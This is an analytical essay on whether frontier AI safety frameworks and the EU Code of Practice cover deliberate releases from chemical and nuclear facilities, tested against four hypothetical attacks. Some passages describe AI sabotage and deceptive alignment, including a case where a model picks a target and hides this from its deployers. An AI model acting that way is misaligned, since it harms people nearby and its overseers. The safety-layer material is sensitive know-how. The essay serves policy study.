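# Whether frontier AI safety frameworks cover sabotage of chemical and nuclear facilities

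## Facility releases, safety frameworks and four test cases

Frontier AI safety frameworks are documents in which developers of the most capable AI models set out which model abilities would call for stronger safeguards and what those safeguards would be. Anthropic and OpenAI published the first ones in late 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies committed to writing one, and four more joined later. Twelve companies had published a framework by December 2025, according to the latest revision of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

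The frameworks address a short list of extreme risks, and nearly all include cyberattacks and some form of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) harm. The CBRN thresholds mostly concern help with making or obtaining weapons. But some chemical plants and nuclear sites already hold enough toxic or radioactive material to kill people off-site, so an attacker could try to sabotage one instead of building a weapon. Depending on how one reads the frameworks, such sabotage might count as a chemical or nuclear risk, a cyber risk, or a risk that no category names and only a general duty would cover.

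### Making a weapon and releasing what a site holds

In a facility release, someone deliberately compromises a site so that harmful material escapes from where its owner keeps it, such as a storage tank or a reactor. Someone making a chemical or radiological weapon has to obtain harmful material or its ingredients, put it into a usable form and bring it to the intended victims. In a facility release, the owner has already produced and stockpiled the material, and the victims are the people who work there or live nearby, so the attacker only has to overcome the site's own protection. The term excludes accidents, even those that release the same gas and do the same harm.

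Security regulators distinguished chemical releases from theft long before AI developers had reason to. From 2007 to 2023, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its parent department ran a program for high-risk chemical sites, under rules that listed more than 300 "chemicals of interest." CISA's 2019 fact sheet, *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards*, sorts these chemicals by security issue. "Release" covers toxic, flammable or explosive material that could escape from a facility, while "theft or diversion" covers material that a thief could use as a weapon or easily turn into one. Chlorine is listed under both, with reporting quantities of 2,500 pounds for toxic release and 500 pounds for theft. Of the nine most commonly reported chemicals on the sheet, three are listed under both issues and six under theft alone.

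The program ended when Congress let its legal authority expire in July 2023, but the distinction is still in use. *Chemical Security*, a September 2026 report from the US Government Accountability Office, refers to chemicals that could be "released, stolen, or diverted." It also cites an official estimate that more than 89 million people live or work within two miles of a US facility using high-risk chemicals. Any one release would reach only a small part of that population.

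The International Atomic Energy Agency's draft *Nuclear Security Glossary* (2020) defines "unauthorized removal" as the theft or other unlawful taking of radioactive material. It defines "sabotage" as a deliberate act against a nuclear facility, or against nuclear material in use, storage or transport, that could endanger people or the environment through radiation. A second definition extends "sabotage" to sites that hold other radioactive material. The glossary's entry on risk distinguishes the two terms by what would ultimately hurt people, either a malicious act with removed material or a release from a sabotaged site.

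In both chemical and nuclear security, the people responsible treat a facility release as a distinct problem, alongside weapons and theft. AI developers don't have to do the same, but when a developer writes "chemical risk" or "nuclear risk" in a framework, it is using terms that cover more than weapons in those fields.

### Why a release normally takes several failures

A control system is the set of computers and instruments that runs an industrial process. In a 2023 guide to securing such equipment, NIST, the US standards institute, describes its basic unit as a loop. A sensor measures something physical, such as a temperature. A controller compares the reading with a target and sends a command to a valve, switch or motor. This changes the process, and the sensor measures again. A loop can take milliseconds or minutes. Operators monitor the process on screens and can change the targets.

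A safety system has a narrower job than the control system, which is to bring the process to a safe state when it crosses a preset limit. It has its own sensors, logic, and valves or switches. Chemical plants, refineries and nuclear sites typically have one. Designers traditionally kept it physically and logically separate from the control system, so that a control system fault could not disable the equipment meant to catch it. NIST notes that some newer designs let the two systems communicate, which gives operators more information but makes the systems less separate.

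Around these two systems engineers add further layers. A reference table from AIChE, the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, includes relief valves and rupture discs, which keep the pressure in a vessel below a set maximum. The reasoning behind the layers is multiplication. The trade magazine article Chemical Processing's *Designing Instrumentation and Control for Process Safety* (2002) takes a process that would have one accident a year with no protection at all. Five independent layers, each of which stops nine accidents in ten, bring the rate down to

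1 × (1/10)⁵ = 1/100,000 per year.

If most of those layers run inside a single control system, they no longer count separately. Industry standards let an operator claim a tenfold risk reduction for the whole control system, and mechanical protection adds another tenfold reduction. The rate therefore falls only to 1/100 per year, a thousand times higher than with independent layers.

Nuclear engineers call the approach defense in depth. In its glossary entry *Defense in depth*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes it as layers arranged so that "no single layer, no matter how robust, is exclusively relied upon." The idea goes back to the 1950s. A 1957 US government report, which the NRC (2016) quotes in a short history, held that even the destruction of a reactor core would not endanger the public "unless two additional lines of defense were also breached." Large accidents tend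 to support this reasoning by showing what happens when protections fail. The textbook *Safety Instrumented Systems* introduces protection layers with the Bhopal disaster, in which the leaking tank held more than the company's own rules allowed.

These layers protect against a deliberate release less than the arithmetic suggests, because multiplying the factors is valid only if the layers fail by chance and independently, and a saboteur chooses which ones to attack. NIST cautions that redundancy may not be enough against a malicious attack, and the IAEA states in its glossary that likelihoods in security can hardly ever be quantified, since they depend on human decisions rather than random faults. Some layers, however, contain no software, so an intruder who controls a plant's computers has not thereby defeated a mechanical relief valve. The layers make a deliberate release hard, though nobody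 can quantify how hard, and an AI model matters here to the extent that it makes several of them easier to overcome at once.

### How a safety framework works

The frameworks differ in detail but follow the same sequence, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) lays out. The Forum is an industry body. Its members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, all of which had frameworks.

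Developers start a safety framework by choosing risk categories. The Forum lists four features that make a risk suitable for a framework: the model adds to the risk beyond what existing tools allow, the harm would be severe and large in scale, there is a credible path to it, and it would happen too quickly, or be too hard to reverse, for a response after the fact. According to the Forum, developers were converging on three categories. It describes CBRN in terms of weapons of mass destruction, cyber in terms of attacks on critical infrastructure and other systems, and autonomous behavior in terms of AI systems acting against human intentions or rapidly improving themselves. A facility release can involve all three, because the material released may be chemical or radioactive, the attack may be a cyberattack, and an AI system may carry it out without a human in charge.

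The developer writes threat models for each category. Each one describes a plausible path from the AI model to a severe outcome and specifies the kind of attacker, the tasks that attacker would find hard and the model abilities that would help. Analysts can start from a catastrophe and work back to the AI model, or start from an ability and ask what misuse it permits. In the Forum's example, an AI model helps people of low or moderate skill develop known chemical weapons.

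Developers use the threat model to set a threshold, a stated level of capability or risk at which stronger safeguards are required. Many thresholds depend on uplift, the extra ability a model gives someone beyond what they could do with other available tools, and developers disagree about which other tools to count. The Forum reports that Anthropic used a fixed baseline from 2023 in its initial assessments, while Microsoft and Amazon compared a model with whatever was available at the time. A moving baseline reflects the tools currently available, but it also permits what the Forum calls "risk creep", in which each new model adds too little to cross the threshold but the total risk keeps growing.

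Developers then evaluate whether a model has reached the threshold or is getting close, before release and often during training and after release as well. METR reports, for example, that Anthropic tested how much Claude 3.7 Sonnet helped novices with biological weapons work and scored it on a biology benchmark. If a model crosses the threshold, developers apply safeguards, including tighter security around the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work, which a thief could copy) and measures to stop users from drawing on the dangerous ability. All twelve frameworks in METR's comparison describe safeguards on deployment, but only nine set capability thresholds, and eight state conditions for halting development.

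The category matters because each step is based on the one before. Suppose a developer's only chemical threat model is a novice who makes a known toxic agent. Evaluators will test for knowledge of making agents, and engineers will train filters to recognize requests for it. The AI model might also be very good at explaining how a plant's protections depend on one another, but no chemical test would show it. If the developer instead files attacks on plants under cyber, evaluators will measure hacking skill, and the safeguards will look for hacking. A safeguard built for another purpose could still catch a facility release by luck, but the developer would have no test result showing whether to expect that.

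A practical reason to keep categories narrow is that knowledge that could enable severe harm often has ordinary uses too. Process safety advice is an extreme case, since its ordinary use is to prevent releases. A threshold wide enough to cover every question about how a plant might fail would include questions that engineers ask as part of their job.

### The four test cases

General claims about "covering" facility releases are hard to check against a framework's text, so four hypothetical incidents are used to make the question more specific. Each incident kills 200 people, and in each the attempt would have failed without the model's help, so none can be dismissed for lack of uplift.

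| Case | Who acts | How | What escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A person with a model's help | Hacks a plant that stores toxic gas | Toxic gas |
| B | A model, with no meaningful human oversight | Hacks a plant that stores toxic gas | Toxic gas |
| C | An insider with a model's process-safety advice | Defeats the protections by hand, without hacking | Toxic gas |
| D | A person with a model's help | Hacks a nuclear or radiological site | Radioactive material |

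Cases B, C and D each change one thing about case A. In case B there is no person for the model to help, which matters for any threshold defined as assistance to someone. Case C involves no hacking, so a cyber threshold limited to breaking into computers does not cover an employee who walks up to the equipment. CISA officials told GAO auditors that the end of the chemical security program had left a gap that poses significant risks of insider attack, because the program had been checking about 500,000 people against the government's terrorist watchlist. Case D changes the material. Some frameworks have a chemical and biological category with no radiological or nuclear part, so a reading that covers the gas plant may not extend to the reactor.

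Real events could combine these cases. In its guidance document *Computer Security for Nuclear Security*, the IAEA warns of cyberattacks that work directly or in combination with physical access and insiders. A combined attack would mix case D with something like case C. This section keeps the cases separate because a framework's wording may cover one but not a similar one.

Coverage also depends on the number of deaths. An event that kills 200 people exceeds some severity thresholds but falls short of others, such as the 1,000 fatalities at which the UK's National Risk Register classes an event as catastrophic. A framework may therefore cover the right kind of harm but exclude a case because it involves too few deaths.

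### Two meanings of sabotage

In the nuclear and chemical fields, sabotage means an attack on a site. The NRC's glossary entry *Radiological sabotage* gives a typical definition: a deliberate act against a plant or transport that could endanger the public by exposure to radiation. Here, facility sabotage means any deliberate act that causes a facility release, whether through hacking, physical access or an insider.

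Writers on AI safety use the same word for something else. AI sabotage is an AI system covertly undermining its own developers or users, for example by hiding flaws in the code it writes for them. It is close to what METR's comparison calls deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while they watch and secretly pursues its own. The victim is the organization that built or runs the model, and there need be no plant, no toxic material and no outside attacker. (CISA's old chemical rules had yet another use. "Sabotage" there was a label for chemicals that become dangerous when someone mixes them with a common material such as water.)

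A section on sabotage in a developer's framework is therefore not evidence that the framework covers cases A, C or D, where a person directs the attack and the model complies. Case B may involve one or both kinds of sabotage. If someone directs a model to attack a plant and leaves the model unattended, it commits facility sabotage without deceiving anyone responsible for the model. If the model chooses the target itself and conceals this from the people who deployed it, the release involves both kinds, and a threshold for AI systems that escape human control might apply even where the chemical and cyber thresholds do not.

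## The view that chemical and nuclear thresholds should concern making weapons

The narrowest view is that a chemical or nuclear threshold should concern only whether a model helps someone make or acquire a weapon. People who hold this view can agree that an attack on a plant would be terrible, but they would deal with it under another heading, such as cyber, or leave it to the plant's owner and the police. The chemical thresholds of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all fit this view. The companies don't discuss releases from facilities when they set these thresholds, so the case for the view has to be inferred from the wording and from the reasons they give for related choices.

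### The current wording

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July 2026. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is in its second version, from April 2026. Meta starts from outcomes it wants to prevent and assesses how much a model would contribute to them, so these outcomes serve as its thresholds.

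| Threshold or outcome | Who gets the model's help | What it helps them do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People with "basic technical backgrounds" | "create/obtain and deploy" chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-resourced team | Develop novel chemical and biological weapons, because the model can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" they lack |
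| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant background | "create known biological or chemical threats" |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody | "develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector"; or the model itself completes the making of a biological threat |
| Meta, CB 1 | People of low or moderate skill | Gain "known medium-impact biological or chemical weapons" |
| Meta, CB 2 | Highly skilled people | Gain "high-impact biological or chemical weapons" equivalent to known agents |
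| Meta, CB 3 | Highly skilled people | Develop "high-impact biological weapons with novel capabilities" |

Anthropic explains its novel-weapons threshold in the most detail. It considers whether a model would let a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs design, validate, formulate and disseminate an agent. To do this with only the best models of 2023, the team would have had to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The weapon must also be capable of consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19. Anthropic reworded the threshold in May 2026 to fit its threat model better, but the new wording still concerns only the development of an agent.

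OpenAI compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021. Only the first half of its Critical threshold could include a chemical agent. The second half, in which the model works without human intervention, is limited to biological threats.

Meta attaches threat scenarios to each outcome. It rates a model as high risk if deploying it could "substantially contribute" to any of these scenarios, meaning that the model would be a material factor. One CB 1 scenario is a small cell becoming able to carry out complex chemical or biological work, and another is a cell learning to increase the impact of an attack that would otherwise do little harm. The CB 2 scenarios involve procuring a high-impact agent and scaling up production, or upgrading a weaker agent.

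Microsoft and Amazon are also among the nine developers that METR lists as having capability thresholds. Their frameworks, published in February 2025, defined the thresholds for all four CBRN types in terms of weapons. Microsoft's threshold covered uplift to someone seeking to develop and deploy such a weapon, and Amazon's covered enabling a non-expert to produce and deploy one.

### How nuclear and radiological risk lost its thresholds

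Anthropic and OpenAI used to include nuclear and radiological weapons too. The trial version of OpenAI's framework, from late 2023, tracked chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological weapons in one category, on a scale from low to critical. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents version 2, released that April, as bringing a sharper focus on the risks that matter most. Version 2 kept thresholds for biological and chemical capabilities but moved nuclear and radiological capabilities to a "research category," for areas that could contribute to severe harm but don't meet all of OpenAI's criteria for tracking. OpenAI promises to develop threat models and ways of measuring capabilities for these areas, but it sets no threshold.

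OpenAI gave its reasons for dropping the threshold in a note in version 2. It wrote that basic information about nuclear weapon design is public, but that the expertise needed to build a working weapon is extensive and classified. A builder would also face physical barriers, including "access to fissile material, specialized equipment, and ballistics." OpenAI concluded that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, and said it would consult US national security officials about how to assess the risk. It continued to train its models to refuse high-risk requests about building weapons. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet the company's legal obligations, repeats these reasons. The upper tiers of its CBRN category cover only biological and chemical threats.

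Anthropic kept nuclear and radiological weapons in its policy for longer. In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the lower threshold, CBRN-3, covered help for people with basic technical backgrounds to "create/obtain and deploy CBRN weapons." The higher one, CBRN-4, covered substantial help to the weapons programs of moderately resourced states. But Anthropic's working definition of CBRN-4 was about biology. To meet it, a model would have to let a team with the skills of new PhD biologists approximate a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team. A model that gave a state similar help with a reactor or a warhead would have met the threshold's general wording, but the working definition gave evaluators no way to measure that help.

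Version 3.0, in February 2026, dropped the radiological and nuclear part. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) attributed the rewrite to the difficulty of making burdensome commitments alone, the ambiguity of capability thresholds and the slow pace of government action. The announcement did not mention nuclear or radiological risk, and the changelog gives no reason for the removal. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a 2026 commentary for the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund suggested that Anthropic may have come to think these risks unlikely to result in catastrophic harm. That is a guess, but a plausible one given how high Anthropic now sets the bar for "catastrophic." Shortly before releasing version 3.0, Anthropic had named radiological and nuclear threats in a separate compliance framework for California's AI transparency law, but in a Risk Report under version 3 it labels its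 weapon threat models "CB weapons."

Meta reached a similar position. According to its changelog, it added nuclear and radiological risk as an "emerging" area in April 2026. The risk might be catastrophic, but Meta thinks it cannot yet evaluate it well enough to include among its outcomes. Its stated reason is that "materials access is a strong bottleneck to nuclear risk," while expert information, which a model could provide, is not. In giving their reasons, neither Meta nor OpenAI mentions attacks on sites that already hold the material.

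### The case for stopping at weapons

A language model mainly supplies knowledge and skill, so it adds most to the danger where attackers lack them. In its novel-weapons threshold, Anthropic describes scarce expertise as "currently the primary barrier." A model that replaces the missing specialist could remove the main obstacle for a well-funded group. A tank of toxic gas is protected by fences, staff, separate safety equipment and mechanical valves, not by a shortage of chemists. Good advice from a chatbot doesn't remove any of these protections.

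This contrast is real but overstated. Few people understand both how to break into an industrial network and how a particular chemical process behaves once its protections fail. An attacker on a well-designed site would probably need both kinds of knowledge, and a model could supply some of it. Weapon-makers, meanwhile, face material barriers that no model removes, and Meta says its evaluations may take account of access to restricted materials and lab facilities. Since both paths involve knowledge and physical obstacles, the argument from expertise supports giving weapons priority only if knowledge makes up more of the difficulty for a weapon-maker than for someone attacking a plant. That seems likely for a novel pathogen but is less obvious for a known toxic chemical, where much of the difficulty may lie in getting and handling the ingredients.

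Severity is a better argument for the view. Anthropic says it focused its early evaluations and safeguards on biological weapons because of their potential consequences. OpenAI writes that the kind of agent described in its Critical threshold could kill millions of people. A pathogen can spread between people and across borders, while a gas cloud disperses. The Bhopal disaster, the worst recorded release from a chemical plant, killed thousands of people, and the test cases in this report involve 200 deaths each. A developer with a limited number of specialist evaluators has good reason to focus them on events that could kill millions.

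But this is mostly an argument for a biological threshold. Chemical agents don't reproduce, and OpenAI ranks chemical threats below biological ones in potential severity. Meta includes "medium-impact" chemical weapons in CB 1. A developer that counts weapons of that size can't leave out a large toxic release just because a pandemic would be worse. It needs another reason, such as a difference in likelihood or in how much a model helps.

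OpenAI and Meta both require that a risk be "net new," and they count an outcome as new if existing tools would not have allowed it at that scale, at that cost or by that type of attacker. A defender of the narrow view might cite this requirement as a reason to exclude plant sabotage, since skilled hackers and determined insiders could attack plants before language models existed. But states have been making chemical weapons for more than a century, and these still qualify because a model might put them within reach of a novice. By the same reasoning, a plant attack would qualify if the attacker could not have managed it alone, which is true by definition of the human attackers in the test cases.

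The remaining argument for this view is that weapon-making is easier to test than sabotage. OpenAI tracks a category only if evaluators can test for capabilities that closely correspond to the potential for severe harm. Making a weapon can be divided into tasks that a test can sample. OpenAI divides the creation of a biological threat into ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release, and its experts write questions for each stage. Release is the last step for someone who already has an agent, but it is nearly the whole of an attack on a facility, and the way to achieve it depends on the site. A good result on one simulated plant might therefore reveal little about another.

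Experience with the narrow thresholds weakens the contrast. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that preset capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated," and gave biology as the example. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. An extensive laboratory trial that Anthropic supported did not settle the matter, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available before they finish.

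The evidence for chemical weapons is even thinner, at least at OpenAI, which says it prioritizes biological evaluations and uses them as indicators for the whole biological and chemical category. Those evaluations measure how well a model can assist with biological work, so readers have to infer its ability to assist with chemical work. If such indirect evidence is acceptable for chemical weapons, the difficulty of direct measurement cannot by itself rule out a threshold for facility releases.

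Supporters of the narrow view can answer that a vaguer threshold would only make things worse. If two years of work on biology left Anthropic uncertain whether its models had crossed a threshold, there would be no hope of applying one that covered every possible attack on every plant. I think this is right about a threshold that broad, and it is the best practical reason for caution. It is a weaker objection to a narrow threshold for facility releases that names a type of attacker and defines a set of tasks, as developers have already done for weapons.

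### OpenAI's nuclear reasons and test case D

OpenAI's reasons for having no nuclear threshold all concern building a bomb, which case D doesn't involve. The operator of a reactor or a spent fuel store already keeps radioactive material on site. An attacker who hacks the site doesn't need fissile material from elsewhere, equipment to shape it into a weapon, or knowledge of ballistics. Meta's point that materials are a bottleneck doesn't apply either, because the attacker doesn't have to acquire them.

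The point about classified knowledge applies only partly to case D. An attacker would need to understand how a site cools, contains and shields its material, which is a different subject from weapon design. Regulators and engineering bodies publish much about this, although operators keep the security arrangements of individual sites confidential. A developer could therefore test a model on some aspects of reactor safety without a security clearance, but would need help from operators or governments to find out whether the model's answers would be useful against a real site.

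OpenAI moved radiological weapons to the research category at the same time, but its reasons also fit them poorly. A device that spreads radioactive material needs neither fissile material nor a classified design. OpenAI calls radiological risks "related but distinct" and says it will put nuclear research first because nuclear risks are probably much more severe. That justifies the order, but it doesn't show that a radiological threshold would be impossible to write or measure.

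Attackers face barriers besides obtaining material. In case D, the attacker still has to get into the site's systems and then overcome its layers of protection, some of which have no software to hack. If those layers are strong enough, OpenAI may be right to have no nuclear threshold, even though its stated reasons don't apply to this case.

The reply does, however, change what a developer has to check. A model cannot supply uranium, so the lack of fissile material holds back a bomb-maker however capable models become. Network access depends partly on hacking skill, which models do supply. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced in August that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was preparing. The announcement is no evidence that Astra could cause a release. But a developer that justifies having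 no threshold by pointing to plant protections has to reassess them as models improve, which is much less necessary with fissile material.

### Reading the thresholds against the test cases

Case A, in which a person hacks a plant that stores toxic gas, comes closest to fitting under Anthropic's non-novel threshold. The wording "create/obtain and deploy" means that an attacker need not make the weapon. Someone who steals toxic gas and uses it against people elsewhere has arguably obtained and deployed a chemical weapon. One could extend this to a hacker who, without moving the gas, obtains it by taking control of the plant and deploys it by releasing it.

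The rest of the text counts against that extension. Anthropic titles the threshold "Non-novel chemical/biological weapons production," and a hacker who takes over a plant doesn't produce a weapon. The threshold also requires a weapon with potential for catastrophic damage, and Anthropic uses "catastrophic" for harms on the scale of existential threats or the destabilization of global systems, far above 200 deaths. A reader could still stretch the wording to cover a much larger release, but an evaluator working from it would be unlikely to design a test for one.

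The 2025 version left slightly more room to include sabotage. In its detailed appendix, Anthropic wrote of "obtaining, producing, or deploying CBRN weapons." Because the wording uses "or" instead of "and," deployment alone is enough. The hacker need not have obtained anything, but the gas in the tank still has to count as a weapon. Anthropic also kept a confidential list of the specific CBRN capabilities that concerned it, so outsiders could not tell whether the list included attacks on plants.

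Anthropic's current recommendations to the industry are broader than the threshold that triggers them. Once a model can help with non-novel weapons, its developer should argue that individuals and small teams using it will not become "significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm". Taken literally, that wording isn't limited to weapons and would cover a sufficiently large attack on a plant. But a model that was good at attacking plants and poor at weapons work would never trigger the recommendation. Anthropic also doesn't commit to following these recommendations unconditionally. It makes firmer promises only for certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors or when they all have strong safety measures.

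Case A probably falls outside OpenAI's High threshold, which concerns novices who "create" chemical threats, in a category that OpenAI introduces as being about creating and using weapons. But OpenAI doesn't define "threats". A leaking gas tank is a chemical threat in the everyday sense, and if the hacker were a terrorist, case A would be one of the "chemical terror events" that OpenAI wants to prevent. Meta's CB 1 includes a scenario about increasing the impact of low-impact attacks, for which Meta lists knowledge of "operational methods" as a relevant capability. On its own, that would describe case A fairly well, but the scenario belongs to an outcome about the proliferation of weapons, which suggests that CB 1 is also limited to weapons.

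Case C adds a problem of skill, because the insider may be an experienced process engineer. Anthropic and OpenAI both pair novices with known weapons and skilled people with novel ones. An expert who releases an ordinary industrial chemical fits neither pairing, even if the plant counts as a weapon. Meta's CB 2 covers skilled people and known agents, but its scenarios are about procuring, producing and upgrading those agents. Case C is also the hardest for supporters of the narrow view to assign to another category, because the insider does no hacking.

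Case B involves no person for the model to help, whereas Anthropic's weapon thresholds and OpenAI's High threshold all describe assistance to people. The part of OpenAI's Critical threshold that applies without human involvement is limited to biology. Anthropic has a separate threshold for misaligned AI systems, but it concerns sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially and irreversibly more likely, which a single gas release would not normally do. Meta comes closer with "physical autonomy," which it lists as an emerging risk and describes as AI that operates infrastructure such as water treatment plants and causes harm through its own malicious behavior or because an attacker exploits it. In the sample capability, which is very close to case B, a model controls physical devices after a human gives it initial directions and then leaves it without meaningful oversight. Meta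 has not made this a formal outcome. The tests it outlines would start with a simple simulated task, such as landing a drone on a particular piece of furniture, and might then move to a controlled real-world environment.

Case D no longer fits Anthropic's framework, even on a stretched reading. Under version 2.2, anyone who accepted that a hacker can "obtain" a weapon by taking over a plant could have applied the argument to a reactor as easily as to a gas tank. Version 3.4 names only chemical and biological weapons, so the argument no longer covers a reactor. OpenAI's research category includes enabling "the creation of a radiological threat," and a reactor made to leak could reasonably count as one. If OpenAI's researchers read the phrase that way, they could study case D under the existing category, but no result would automatically trigger a safeguard, because the category has no threshold.

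## The view that broad definitions of chemical and nuclear risk already include facility releases

A developer can define a risk broadly and still set narrow thresholds for it. The EU, OpenAI, Google and xAI (the developer of Grok) all define CBRN risk in terms that don't require anyone to make a weapon. Read broadly, these definitions already include facility releases, so a developer that never considers such releases has overlooked part of a risk it committed to manage.

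### What the EU definition covers

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, lists four risks that every signatory must assess, starting with CBRN. The Code dates from July 2025 and is voluntary. Developers who sign it can use it to show that they meet the EU AI Act's obligations for the most capable general-purpose models.

The first of the CBRN definition's two sentences covers risks from enabling CBRN "attacks or accidents." The second gives examples in which a model might make it much easier for malicious actors to get started, or let them do much more harm, in the "design, development, acquisition, release, distribution, and use of related weapons or materials."

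By itself, "chemical attack" could mean an attack with a chemical weapon or any attack that hurts people through chemicals. The word "accidents" favors the wider meaning. In ordinary speech, a nuclear accident happens at a reactor or another site that holds radioactive material, and a chemical accident is usually a leak or an explosion at a plant. If a model's contribution to an accidental gas leak counts, it would be strange to exclude its contribution to a deliberate one. The drafters may have been thinking of laboratory leaks, or of people who accidentally poison others while trying to make a weapon. That would explain why they included biological accidents, but it doesn't explain nuclear accidents as well.

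CISA also used "release" for chemicals that could escape from a site. In the Code, the word appears in a list whose other items are stages in the life of a weapon, so it may only mean releasing an agent that someone has made. But the list has a separate entry for "use," which suggests that "release" covers something "use" does not.

The words "or materials" in the Code give the broad reading its strongest support. Anthropic's threshold covers case A only if a tank of gas counts as a weapon. The Code doesn't require this, because chlorine in a tank is a chemical material and spent reactor fuel is a nuclear material, whether or not a court would call either one a weapon.

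Even if none of these words fitted, the definition could still cover facility releases, because its second sentence only gives examples. The Code's glossary defines "including" as introducing a minimum set and indicating further items. The CBRN definition uses "includes", but it is hard to see why the drafters would have wanted a different rule.

Case A, the hacked gas plant, fits this definition fairly easily. The model enables an attack, the harm is chemical, and the attacker releases a hazardous material. Case D fits for the same reasons, with radioactive material in place of gas. In case C, the insider already has access to the plant but doesn't know how to defeat its protections, so the model lowers a knowledge barrier. Case C fits even though it involves no hacking, because the definition doesn't depend on the method.

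Case B fits the definition less easily, because "enabling" suggests that somebody else carries out the attack, and "malicious actors" suggests people. However, the first sentence of the definition doesn't specify whom the model enables, and the Code's list of possible sources of risk includes capabilities to control physical systems and access to critical infrastructure. The Code also defines insider threats to a developer as hostile operations by humans, AI models or AI systems. The CBRN definition has no similar wording, so it is arguable at best that it covers case B.

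One item in the Code's list of sources of risk counts against the broad reading. It groups CBRN capabilities with "other such weapon acquisition or proliferation capabilities," and "other such" implies that CBRN capabilities are about weapons too. A defender of the broad reading can reply that the list is expressly non-exhaustive and describes where risks come from, while the definition of the risk itself uses the wider phrase.

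Under the Code, signatories should interpret the list of risks in good faith in doubtful cases like this, considering the probability and severity of harm and the AI Act's definition of systemic risk. Severity favors the broad reading, since a gas release that kills 200 people is equally severe whether the gas came from a weapon or an industrial tank. The Act's definition gives it less support, because it requires a risk that can spread "at scale across the value chain," and a leak at one plant stays local. However, an attack with a small chemical weapon also stays local, and the Code clearly covers it. In both cases the possibility of scale comes from the model, which could help many attackers at once.

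### OpenAI's definition and its tiers

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is also the company's public summary of the safety framework that the Code requires. It copies the Code's CBRN definition almost word for word, changing "This includes" to "such as by," which keeps the list of examples just as open. It also counts a risk as systemic if a model would materially contribute to more than 50 deaths in a single incident, a threshold that all four test cases exceed.

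The tiers that follow this definition are much narrower. OpenAI describes them as measuring uplift in "weapons and threat development." Tiers 2 and 3 have essentially the same wording as the High and Critical thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, so they are about creating known or novel biological or chemical threats. Tier 1 is for models that offer little beyond public information or give experts minor help.

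Suppose a new model is poor at weapons work but extremely good at explaining how to defeat a chemical plant's protections. It doesn't meet Tier 2, which requires that a model can help a novice make a toxic agent. It doesn't meet Tier 3 either, because an ordinary industrial gas is neither a novel threat nor a biological one. The model therefore stays in Tier 1 however good its advice on plants becomes, even though the danger falls inside OpenAI's definition of CBRN risk.

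OpenAI could still act on such a danger. It describes deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold as a holistic judgment, and it won't deploy a model with unacceptable remaining risk unless it adds safeguards. But if its threat models and tiers leave out chemical and nuclear plants, someone would have to notice the danger in another way.

The same mismatch affects all nuclear and radiological risk, which OpenAI's definition names but no tier above the first mentions. The company's reasons, given elsewhere, concern bomb-building and classified knowledge. The Code's examples of evaluation methods include "proxy evaluations for classified materials," meaning tests on similar but unclassified problems, so it doesn't treat secrecy as a complete obstacle.

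Case B may fit better under OpenAI's loss of control heading, which is defined to include autonomous conduct that would be murder or assault if a human did it. That definition covers a model that hacks a gas plant and kills 200 people. However, the tiers under this heading measure how well a model completes long projects and avoids detection. A model capable of case B might reach a high tier because of those general skills, but the tier, again, would not show that plants were at risk.

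### Google's reference scenarios

Google's CBRN thresholds don't list weapons, so they are more likely to cover a facility release. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* 3.1 (2026), which Google DeepMind still listed as the latest version in July, defines CBRN risk as models assisting in the "development, preparation, and/or execution" of a CBRN threat. Because of "and/or," help with execution alone is enough. Someone who opens a valve on a tank of toxic gas could be said to execute a chemical threat without having developed anything, though Google doesn't define "threat."

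This wording covers more than the original version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, which had a category for biosecurity but none for chemical, radiological or nuclear risk. Google has since added these categories, while Anthropic and OpenAI have dropped their nuclear and radiological thresholds.

Google sets two levels for CBRN risk. A model reaches the main level, called uplift level 1, if it gives actors with low to medium resources uplift "in reference scenarios" that leads to "additional expected harm at severe scale." Google measures this added harm against a world without generative AI. A lower "tracked" level, new in version 3.1, applies to attacks that could cause "significant but not severe harm." An April 2026 update to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) says the tracked levels should help Google find less extreme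 risks sooner.

The lower, tracked level could matter for the test cases because Google gives no number of deaths for either "severe" or "significant." If 200 deaths are not severe, they might still be significant. A model that reached the tracked level would need safeguards and a review before external release. The main level requires more, including a safety case, which is a structured argument that the risk is acceptably low.

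"Expected harm" is also ambiguous. Suppose one model raises the yearly chance of a release that kills 200 people by 10 percentage points, which adds 20 expected deaths a year. Another raises the yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people by 0.001 percentage points, which adds 10. If Google adds up expected deaths, it should worry more about the first model. If each event has to be severe in itself, a release that kills 200 people might never count toward the main level, however likely it became.

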